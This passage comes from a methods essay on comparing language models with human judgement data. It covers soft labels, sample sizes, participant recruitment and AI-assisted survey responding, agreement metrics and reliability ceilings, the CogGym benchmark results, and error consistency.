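| Blurred animal: is it a wolf? | Nearly all near 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Lukewarm praise: is it supportive? | Nearly all near 50 | 50 | 85 |

People are unsure about the animal but fairly sure that the praise is half-hearted. If everyone had to answer yes or no, all three items could produce an even split. The individual ratings distinguish the dress from the other two, and the confidence ratings distinguish the animal from the praise.

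Ying and colleagues found examples of these patterns. Participants often gave intermediate ratings with high confidence, so a rating near the middle did not always mean doubt. On some irony and fantasy items, participants split between the two ends of the scale and were confident in their answers. One such item was "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one."

When the aim is to compare a machine with people, it matters less if people judge their own confidence badly, as some researchers object, because overconfidence is part of the behaviour to be matched. An evaluator who can't use a confidence scale could ask each person the same yes/no question twice, some time apart. People with a firm view should mostly repeat their answer, while people who were guessing will often change it.

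### Early evidence from image recognition

The best-known early test of soft labels came from image recognition. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created CIFAR-10H by collecting human answers for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. The pictures are only 32 pixels square, which helped by leaving room for disagreement, since people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of such different things.

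Each of 2,571 online workers sorted 200 pictures by clicking one of ten labels for each picture. The positions of the labels varied from person to person. The researchers removed 14 workers who did badly on obvious pictures that appeared occasionally. That left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each picture.

They then trained eight types of neural network on these pictures, once with the official labels and once with the human distributions, and tested them on other pictures. Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a deliberately unfamiliar set in which gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses. It also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

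Peterson and colleagues also tried artificial soft labels. One method, mixup, blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Another gave every picture of a cat the average pattern of human answers for cats. Using the human answers for each individual picture brought the networks closer to human uncertainty than either method did.

The gains in accuracy were small but appeared for every network and every test set, which shows that human disagreement contains useful information about pictures. However, the comparison used the same pictures throughout, so it does not show whether collecting 51 answers per picture is a better use of a budget than labelling more pictures. Each person also made only one forced choice per picture, so the data cannot separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty.

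### How many people to ask

If a share p of n randomly chosen people gives an answer, the usual approximate 95% interval around that share is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

If 60% of 20 participants choose an answer, the 95% confidence interval is about ±21 percentage points. It runs from 39% to 81%, so the evaluator can't tell whether most people would choose that answer. With 100 participants, the interval narrows to about ±10 points. Halving it again takes four times as many participants.

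Ying and colleagues collected about ten responses per item on average, which gives an interval of roughly ±30 points. The ambiguous stories had only four responses per item. The averages for whole tasks are more reliable because each pools between 120 and 660 responses. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that answer keys often differ from people's judgements than evidence of how people would divide on any one item.

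If the same people rated many items, their pooled responses are less informative than the same number of independent responses. A participant who finds everything offensive will raise the rating of every comment they see. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by repeatedly sampling from real ratings. They took an artificial model that drew its answers from the human ratings, made a copy with 30% of the answers randomly changed, and tested how many ratings it took to detect the difference.

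One dataset contained social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. A simulation that ignored the batches needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy, while one that accounted for them needed 2,500. Evaluators should therefore give each participant a permanent anonymous code and use it in the analysis.

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can collect a few ratings on each of many items or many ratings on each of a few. Evaluators usually collect three to five ratings per item and combine them into one label. *Forest vs Tree*, an earlier study from the same group (Pandita, Korn and colleagues), found that more than ten ratings per item works better when the evaluator wants to capture the spread of opinion, and that 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

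The later study's results are more mixed. In one dataset, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Some measures of the whole distribution detected the difference with 1,000 ratings, at 100 per conversation, while accuracy against the majority answer needed 5,000. For the toxic comments, one rating per comment was often the best choice for measuring accuracy. These calculations don't account for how well the items represent an ability. A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover only ten items, which is too few for a broad ability such as theory of mind.

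### Who takes part

Recruiting more participants reduces sampling error but does not correct an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 80% of younger adults and 40% of older adults find a joke acceptable. If three quarters of the sample are young, about 70% will find it acceptable. If only 40% of the population is young, the true figure is 56%. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would still give an estimate of about 70%, only more precisely. The evaluator can set quotas for each group or weight the answers afterwards, but both require knowing which groups tend to answer differently.

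Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, cite research in which demographic background affected judgements of offensiveness, and political attitudes affected judgements of sexism. For such topics, they recommend reporting participants' age, gender, country and political orientation where relevant, while respecting their privacy. Studies that ask participants about a picture of a truck can probably report less.

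Inattentive participants make a population look more divided than it is. If 95% of attentive people choose one of two answers and one participant in ten clicks at random, the observed share falls to 90.5%, and the apparent minority almost doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. Attention checks help identify some of these participants by asking questions with an obvious answer, such as Peterson's clear pictures. Ying and colleagues report no such checks, so part of the disagreement they found may be due to inattention.

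The check used to exclude participants must not depend on the judgement being studied. An evaluator who removed everyone with unusual views on irony would raise agreement by deleting the variation the benchmark is supposed to record. It is safer to fix the exclusion rule before collecting data and to report the results with and without the excluded participants.

### Participants who use AI

Most researchers recruit through online platforms that pay people to complete studies, and some participants now use a language model to answer. This is especially damaging to a benchmark of human-likeness, because language models tend to give more uniform answers than people do, and their answers make the human data more similar to the output of the systems being tested. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question, but a fifth of the participants submit a model's answer, and the model always chooses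 the more popular option. The recorded split would then be 68 to 32.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish participants who use AI to help with some answers from those who delegate the entire study to an AI agent. They add that people may behave differently just because they suspect others are using AI. In their pilot study, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but many answers seemed machine-written.

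Estimates of full delegation vary widely between platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. Five of the tests caught many agents and almost no people. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

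These figures don't count AI agents directly, because a person who pastes in text from elsewhere can also fail. A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write, though the figure for Mechanical Turk was about 16%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool, and that the study used participants with high approval ratings. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was the worst of the platforms they tested.

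Zhang and colleagues also showed that suspect responses can change a result. They asked participants how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average answer was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people surveyed in person. Once they removed the responses that failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

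Typing patterns were the most effective test for detecting AI agents. Other tests used instructions in transparent text that only software would read, or questions that require knowledge few people have. Slider movements were not among the five effective tests, so a study that uses only sliders should probably include at least one typed question. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, so researchers should keep changing them, although the agent cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1.

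Asking participants not to use AI and blocking copy and paste both help somewhat, according to Rilla and colleagues, although too much emphasis on AI can make participants suspicious. For a small reference set, the evaluator can supervise participants in person or by video. This costs more but provides verified human participants to compare with the online sample.

### What to report

Readers can judge human data only if they know how researchers collected it. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which are measurements of how people do on a test given to AI. It concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

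Kunilovskaya and colleagues found similar gaps in a larger review of 2,667 human annotation tasks from language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but annotators' training for only 18.7% and their language proficiency for 24.0%. Only 34.1% of the tasks had published guidelines. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that used people to build datasets. The real figures may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mentioned human annotation prominently.

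AI companies' own reports have similar problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, recommends reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

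Publishing every individual answer with an anonymous participant code would also help a benchmark of human-likeness. Other researchers could then recompute the soft labels, compare groups and try different exclusion rules. They could also estimate the reliability ceiling, which is the best match to the data that we could expect from any model.

### Cost and artificial substitutes

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that human data take time and money to collect, especially when each person gives several graded ratings. But simple judgements can be cheap. Workers who labelled images for CIFAR-10H received $1.50 each for about 15 minutes, or roughly $3,900 in total before platform fees. That is only $6 an hour, and most benchmark items take longer than labelling a picture. Even at $15 an hour and 30 seconds per answer, though, paying 50 people to answer each of 200 short questions would cost about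 $1,250 before fees.

Expert work costs far more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that recording the details of 72 annotation tasks by hand took €6,300 of staff time. They then had a language model do the same for 2,667 tasks, for €8,300. The model's answers matched the experts' final answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately gave matching answers 79.2% of the time.

Using a model was reasonable here because the question was what the papers reported, and the researchers could check the model's answers against a reference set made by people. Using a model in place of human participants to test human-likeness is circular. If one language model provides the reference answers and another matches them, the result shows only that the two models are alike. Peterson and colleagues objected similarly to soft labels generated by a neural network, because without human data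 nobody knows whether the similarities the network has learned are the right ones.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Each pair also had answers from 100 people. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so the nine together gave only about as much information as two independent judges.

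Researchers have also trained models to imitate participants, but these models also need testing against people. A builder can check a substitute for participants on a random sample of items that people have answered. If the substitute reproduces the distribution of human answers, it may be good enough for similar items, but not for a new population or a new kind of task. It also shouldn't provide the reference answers for testing itself or closely related models.

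A cheaper design is to collect human answers for a random subset of the benchmark and compare people and machines only on those items. The builder can still use a language model beforehand to find confusing instructions and ambiguous questions, to avoid paying participants to answer flawed items.

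## Measuring how closely answers match

To show how closely a model's answers match people's, most studies report either a correlation between average answers or a distance between distributions of answers. A model can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. Either score also needs to be compared with the score between two groups of people, because they never match each other perfectly.

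### Comparing averages

The most common measure is the squared correlation, R². The evaluator takes the mean human answer and the mean model answer for each item and calculates Pearson's correlation, r:

r = covariance of the human and model means / (standard deviation of the human means × standard deviation of the model means)

Squaring r gives R², the share of the variation in the human means that a straight-line prediction from the model's means would account for. R² is useful for testing whether a model's ratings rise and fall with people's from item to item, even if the two sets of ratings use different scales.

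However, R² doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. Suppose people's mean ratings of four items are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the model's are 60, 70, 80 and 90. Each model mean is 50 plus half the human mean, so the points lie on a straight line and R² is 1. But the model is off by 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, or 25 on average. A model that put the items in the opposite order, with means of 80, 60, 40 and 20, would also have an R² of 1, because its correlation with the human means is −1 and squaring removes the minus sign.

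The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap, reveals both problems, but it can favour a model that can't tell the items apart. In this example, a model that answers 50 to everything is off by only 20 points on average, so it beats the model with the perfect correlation. Reporting both kinds of measure is safer. *From sound to source* does this when comparing how well people and models recognise everyday sounds, giving a rank correlation and a root-mean-squared error, which penalises large gaps more heavily.

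Some researchers instead use R² to mean 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared errors to the sum of the squared deviations of the human means from their own average. For the first model above, this is 1 − 3,000/2,000, or −0.5, which means that predicting the average every time would have given a smaller squared error. A reader who sees only "R²" can't tell whether this model would score a perfect 1 or −0.5.

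In multiple-choice tasks, evaluators often treat each option as a data point and correlate the share of people who chose it with the share of model runs that did. Options that nobody would choose can inflate the correlation. If people split 60/40/0/0 over four options and the model splits 40/60/0/0, the squared correlation (R²) is 0.73, even though most people chose the first option and most model runs chose the second. Using few items also inflates R². Guesses unrelated to the human means still produce an average R² of 1/(k − 1) over k items, which is 0.11 for ten items.

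### Comparing distributions

As the example of reading a partner's messages showed, a model that always answers 50 can match a divided group's average without matching anyone's actual answer. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the share of people who chose each point on the scale with the share of model answers at that point.

The simplest such measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each answer. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that this measure ignores how far apart the options are. If everyone chose "disagree", for example, an answer of "strongly agree" counts as no more wrong than "agree".

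The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, takes the order of the options into account. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures how much earth one would have to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. For n ordered options, with the cumulative share at an option being the share of answers at or below it, the formula is:

distance = sum over the first n − 1 options of |human cumulative share − model cumulative share| / (n − 1)

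Dividing by n − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unordered options, such as a choice between three suspects, need a measure that does not depend on position. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for human shares h and model shares m is the sum of h × log(h/m) over the options. It becomes infinite if anyone chooses an option that the model never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

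Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(human, average) + ½ × KL(model, average)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a divergence of 0.04 is a distance of 0.20. A paper should make clear which of the two it reports.

The table applies these measures to an invented question about an act, with the possible answers "wrong", "it depends" and "acceptable". Half the people say "wrong" and half say "acceptable". For the mean, "wrong" counts as 0, "it depends" as 50 and "acceptable" as 100.

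| System | Mean (people: 50) | Total variation | Earth mover's | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "it depends" | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Always says "wrong" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Picks at random | 50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The system that always says "it depends" never gives an answer that any person gave, so it gets the worst possible total variation and Jensen–Shannon scores. Its earth mover's distance is no worse than that of a system that agrees with half the people, because "it depends" is close to both groups' answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the same effect in real data. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, that option is usually next to the most popular human answer, so the earth mover's distance penalises the model much less than total variation does.

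Picking at random gives the best score on all three distances, so evaluators should always report a random guesser's score, particularly on questions that divide people.

Small samples make distributions look further apart than they are. If a population is evenly split on a yes/no question and an evaluator draws two groups of ten people from it, the total variation distance between the groups' answers will average about 0.18. With 100 people in each group, it falls to about 0.06. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had 350 survey respondents in some demographic groups and only 15 in others, so it resampled each group's answers 1,000 times to estimate how much the distance could vary by chance.

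All these distances compare one item at a time, so they cannot show whether a simulated person's answers to different questions fit together. They also cannot show whether people and the model make mistakes on the same items, which error consistency measures.

### Sampling answers or asking for a forecast

An evaluator can get a distribution of answers from a language model by asking the same question many times, or by asking the model once to estimate how a group of people would answer. The two methods give very different results.

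Wu and colleagues found that models' repeated answers varied less than people's answers. Variability was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) sampled 30 ratings per item from each of several models, and found in a follow-up that Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same rating every time.

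Forecasts come much closer to the human data than repeated answers do. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median distance from people was 0.29 with repeated answers and 0.11 with a forecast. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar gap on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.056–0.090 when models gave single answers and 0.011–0.023 when they gave a distribution.

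Wu and colleagues use forecasts for all the distribution results in CogGym, and acknowledge that forecasts and repeated answers measure different things. A forecast measures how well a model predicts what people will do. A pollster can correctly predict that 30% of people will refuse a request without refusing it 30% of the time herself. Forecasts are the right test for a model that will help researchers pilot surveys. To claim that a model behaves as a population does, an evaluator needs to sample the model's own answers repeatedly.

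### The reliability ceiling

Even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with the human means, because each mean comes from a limited number of people. The reliability ceiling estimates the highest correlation a model could reach.

Suppose 40 people rate each item, and the whole population's mean ratings would have a variance of 400 across items. Sampling noise adds a variance of 50 to the observed means, for a total of 450. The reliability of the observed means is the share of this total that comes from real differences between items, which is 400/450, or 0.89.

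The evaluator can't observe the population's averages but can estimate the reliability by splitting the participants randomly into two halves of 20 and correlating the halves' means. With half as many people, the noise variance doubles to 100. The two halves share only the real differences, so the expected correlation is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.80. This is too low for the full sample, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

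reliability of the full sample = 2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.80) / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89

The result depends on the split, so evaluators usually average over many random splits. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero when the halves correlate negatively, because the formula gives no meaningful result in that case.

Now take a perfect model, whose answers equal the population's averages. Its covariance with the observed means is 400, because the noise is unrelated to its answers. The standard deviations are √400 for the model and √450 for the observed means, so:

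r = 400 / (√400 × √450) = 0.94

r² = 400² / (400 × 450) = 400/450 = 0.89

The squared correlation of a perfect model therefore equals the reliability, on average. *Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task* gives the general rule that the highest possible correlation between any two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The perfect model here is a special case because it always gives the same answer, so its reliability is 1. If a model's answers vary, its mean over a few runs is noisy too, which lowers the highest possible correlation.

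Not all researchers use this ceiling. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* treats the corrected split-half correlation as the upper limit for the model's unsquared correlation, then divides the model's correlation by this limit and squares the result. By that method, the perfect model in this example would explain (0.94/0.89)², or about 113%, of the explainable variance.

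CogGym's human reference has the same feature. Wu and colleagues correct each experiment's split-half correlation, square it and average the squares over experiments. In the example, this gives 0.89², or 0.79, which is how well a second group of 40 people should predict the first group's means. This is a sensible standard for comparing a model with people, but a perfect model would exceed it because the second group's means are also noisy.

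The split-half method needs several people to answer the same items. In the slot-machine task, each player sees a different sequence of wins and losses, so there are no shared items to average. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) propose estimating how predictable people are by using language models trained on large amounts of choice data. They trust these estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

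### CogGym

CogGym, from September 2026, applies these measures to 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most concern everyday reasoning about questions such as who is to blame for an accident, what somebody wants, or how a stack of blocks will fall. More than 30 laboratories contributed.

Wu and colleagues describe each experiment in machine-readable files containing the instructions, materials, questions and human answers. Software uses these files to build a web page for human participants or a prompt for a model, so both get nearly the same test. An AI agent drafts the files, and a researcher compares the resulting page with the original experiment and sends back corrections. This takes about an hour per experiment. The team also asked the original authors to check whether any changes could have affected how participants behaved.

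They ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on each question. The table shows the best score in each category. They compared distributions using the earth mover's distance for slider questions and a Jensen–Shannon measure for multiple-choice questions.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 91 | 82 | 85 |
| R² of means: best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
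| R² of means: human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| R² of means: random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distribution distance: best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distribution distance: between halves of the participants | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distribution distance: random answers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² in all three categories. On text, the best models were far better than chance but well short of people. On video, the best forecast of the human distribution was only slightly better than a uniform guess. Only Gemini and Qwen models have video scores, so the video results don't cover Claude or GPT.

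Squaring the corrected correlations makes little difference here because the human data are highly reliable. The true ceilings for R² are at most 0.04 above the human references, so the models' shortfall is slightly larger than the table shows.

A bigger problem is that the human references come from the 172 experiments with enough individual data, while the model scores cover the whole collection. Wu and colleagues also report model scores for the 179 experiments where they could estimate reliability. On these, the best text score is almost the same (0.60) and the best image score is 0.53, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's video score is only 0.23.

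The two video scores are hard to reconcile. If Gemini had a valid score on all 85 video experiments, averaging 0.43, and averaged 0.23 on the 62 reliable ones, it must have averaged about 0.97 on the other 23, which would be higher than the human reference. Missing scores may explain some of the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, 0.23 is the fairer figure to compare with the human 0.92, because both come from nearly the same experiments.

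Ten runs per question were probably enough for most models. Gemma 4's text score stayed at 0.48 or 0.49 as the number of runs rose from 5 to 50. But this was an easy case, because Gemma's answers hardly vary. GPT-5.2's answers vary much more, so having only ten runs may have lowered its score more.

### Model size and release date

Larger models matched people better. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, the text score rose from 0.10 with 1 billion parameters to 0.25 with 3 billion, 0.35 with 8 billion and 0.48 with 70 billion. Across all the open models, the correlation between size and text score was 0.81. *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets of group behaviour, also found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

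Newer models scored higher too, but mostly because they were larger. When Wu and colleagues took size into account, release date had no significant effect on the open models' R² for text or images, and a small positive effect for video. They could not do this for closed models, whose sizes are not public. Progress on text has been slow. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.52, and GPT-5.2, released more than a year later, scored 0.51. On images, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

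Over the same two years, models came close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH and the coding test HumanEval. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train for such tests more easily because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for a question like how much blame a careless driver deserves. Accuracy and R² are different scales, so the rates of improvement aren't exactly comparable, but the models' fit to people's answers clearly had room to rise and mostly rose slowly.

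Averages also hide large differences between experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on physical reasoning, with a mean R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. It could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another from the same paper. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to do well and badly on the same experiments as Gemini, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses.

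### Replication and contamination

A low score could also come from poor human data or from mistakes in converting an experiment. To check this, Wu and colleagues reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants. The new human means matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is good evidence that most of the gap is real. It also tests the human data more strictly than splitting one group in half, because the new participants came from a different sample at a later date. By this standard, the gap between people and Gemini is 0.22, smaller than the gap of 0.34 between the best text score and its reference. Gemini's deficit also varied across experiments. It matched the original participants better than the new participants did in 3 of the 15 experiments, but scored only 0.21 and 0.15 in two video experiments.

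To test whether models recognised the studies, the team also showed them the materials of 175 experiments, without identifying details, and asked for each paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. The correlations between how accurately models gave a study's title and how well they fit its human data were 0.10 to 0.12, and were not significant.

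These correlations are too imprecise to rule out a small effect, and a model could have learned a study's results without memorizing its title. But contamination would normally make a model's answers look more like people's, so it can't explain why the scores are low. If it did raise the scores, the real resemblance would be even weaker.

### Are the models too good to look human?

Wu and colleagues reject the explanation that models fit poorly because they are better than people and so don't reproduce human mistakes. They had deliberately chosen experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible. In the 11 that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.46).

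With only 11 experiments, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that people and Gemini are equally accurate. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from Gemini being about 11 percentage points more accurate to people being about 23 points more accurate.

In the same 11 experiments, Gemini matched people's answers better when it was more accurate relative to them (r = 0.72, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.93). If superior accuracy caused the poor fit, the correlation should have been negative. However, this result covers only one model and 11 of 258 experiments, and a model has little room to outperform people who are already close to the best possible score.

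Wu and colleagues add that most of the other experiments ask for judgements with no correct answer. A model can't be more accurate than people on these, but it can be more literal or apply a rule more rigidly. In one experiment, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51, and participants estimate the probability of various prices. People gave the literal price a probability of only about 19%, while Gemini gave it 100% in every run. In another, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the program that produced them was likely to produce 41. Only 18% said yes. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, because all the numbers were odd.

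Other failures are plain mistakes. When asked to identify an object under a cloth, 97% of people correctly chose a bicycle, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table in every run.

Research on risky choices further supports the idea that models can be too rational to look human. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) used the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected winnings are infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount to play. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the expected winnings finite, they classified 26 of 28 models as "computationally rational" because the models' bids followed the calculation of expected winnings. Other versions of the game gave more mixed results.

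The explanation that Wu and colleagues reject may therefore hold for some tasks. It is implausible for video and physical reasoning, where models make obvious errors, but 11 accuracy scores can't rule it out for gambles, bargaining or language interpretation.

### Newer models

The newest models in CogGym date from April 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. Studies from November 2026 that tested some of these stronger models on other tasks suggest that too little variation is still a problem.

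Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash play the participants in 15 social science experiments. They compared effect sizes using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If two groups of people average 50 and 55 with a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.25. If a model's answers match both means exactly but have a standard deviation of 2, d is 2.5, ten times too large.

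The three models usually got the direction of an effect right, but their average error in effect size (d) was between 1.25 and 3.90. In one study, each model gave identical answers throughout a pair of conditions. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had an average error of 0.80. Ye and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the training that makes models helpful and agreeable, but a comparison of four models from different developers can't establish the cause.

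Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, asked eight language models how a household would respond to an unexpected 10% rise or fall in its future earnings. They gave the models the demographic details of 1,000 real households and compared the answers with those households' own, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower values mean a closer match. Most of the models scored between 1.22 and 2.47, worse than the 0.66 that choosing uniformly among the seven options would have scored. In a hiring experiment, the language models switched abruptly from one job to another as the pay gap changed, whereas real applicants shifted gradually. Systems that assign a probability directly to each option matched people more closely in both tasks.

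The same study shows that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Another of its measures was how often a model's answer was more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer. If 60% of people give one answer and 40% give another, a model that always gives the first answer will be more typical than a random person 40% of the time, while one random person will be more typical than another only 24% of the time. In a set of economic games, several language models scored higher than people on this measure even though they missed much of the spread in people's answers.

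Other work supports the suspicion that training is partly responsible. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that this stage reduced the match with human behaviour across model families and sizes, according to Oh and Gobet. *SimBench* reports a trade-off between this kind of training and the ability to simulate diverse opinions. If training is partly responsible, larger models may continue to predict people's average answers better while their own answers remain much less varied than people's.

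## Comparing errors, robustness and stated reasons

A model and a group of people can both get 80% of a test right while missing different questions. Even where their answers agree, the model may have used a rule that no person would use, and a small change to the questions could then make their answers differ. Evaluators therefore compare which questions people and models miss, alter the questions, or ask for the reasoning behind each answer.

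### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure they call error consistency. Two solvers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Solvers with high accuracy will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this. If their accuracies are a and b, the formulas are:

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

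Suppose two solvers each get 80% of items right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. On a test of 100 items, each solver misses 20. At 76% agreement, they share 8 of those misses, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

A value of 1 means that the two solvers always miss the same items, and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. A negative value means that each tends to succeed where the other fails. When both solvers are equally accurate, a value of 0.25 would result if one copied a quarter of its answers from the other and worked out the rest independently (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

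The measure does not depend on which wrong answer each solver gives. If one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry, they still count as agreeing, because both are wrong. Klein and colleagues mention a later variant, used on language models, that compares the answers themselves.

Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency for people and 16 image-recognition networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. Some of the pictures were the mixtures of shape and texture from Geirhos's earlier work. On these, people's average consistency with one another was 0.331, which is a reference point for the networks, much as the reliability ceiling is for correlations. Average consistency with people was only 0.068 for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

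The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had described as the best current model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Its consistency with people was 0.066, no better than the ordinary networks', but its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. In general the networks agreed with one another more than people did, even when their designs were quite different. For silhouettes, however, networks that were better at recognising photographs also made more human-like errors.

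Two solvers can show high consistency while using different methods, since almost any method will fail on a badly blurred photograph. Low consistency is more informative, provided that the solvers have similar accuracy and there are enough items to measure consistency well.

### How many items it takes

Many published values of error consistency have no confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculate these intervals by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then recalculate error consistency. They repeat this many times and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

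The intervals are wide. In a simulation with a true value of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. For the two solvers in the example above, a standard approximation gives an interval from 0.03 to 0.47 with 100 items, and from 0.18 to 0.32 with 1,000.

Klein and colleagues then reanalysed a 2021 comparison of people with 52 networks. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the networks, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have been the second best. The evidence for a gap between people and these networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which network is most similar to people.

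A difference in accuracy also limits how high error consistency can be. If a person gets 95% of items right and a model gets 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of items, and their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.15. If only one solver gets everything right, error consistency is 0, and if both do, it is undefined. A low value may therefore show only that one solver is more accurate than the other.

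Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver and an accuracy of around 75%, with a maximum of 90%. The strongest language models make too few errors to compare on many existing benchmarks, so the evaluator needs harder items, though not so hard that people start guessing.

Language models can share weaknesses too, as Gemini and Claude did in CogGym. Wu and colleagues concluded that switching to another developer's model would probably not close the gap between models and people. They suggested looking first at the experiments where the two models differ, since these may show where the models make different assumptions about a task.

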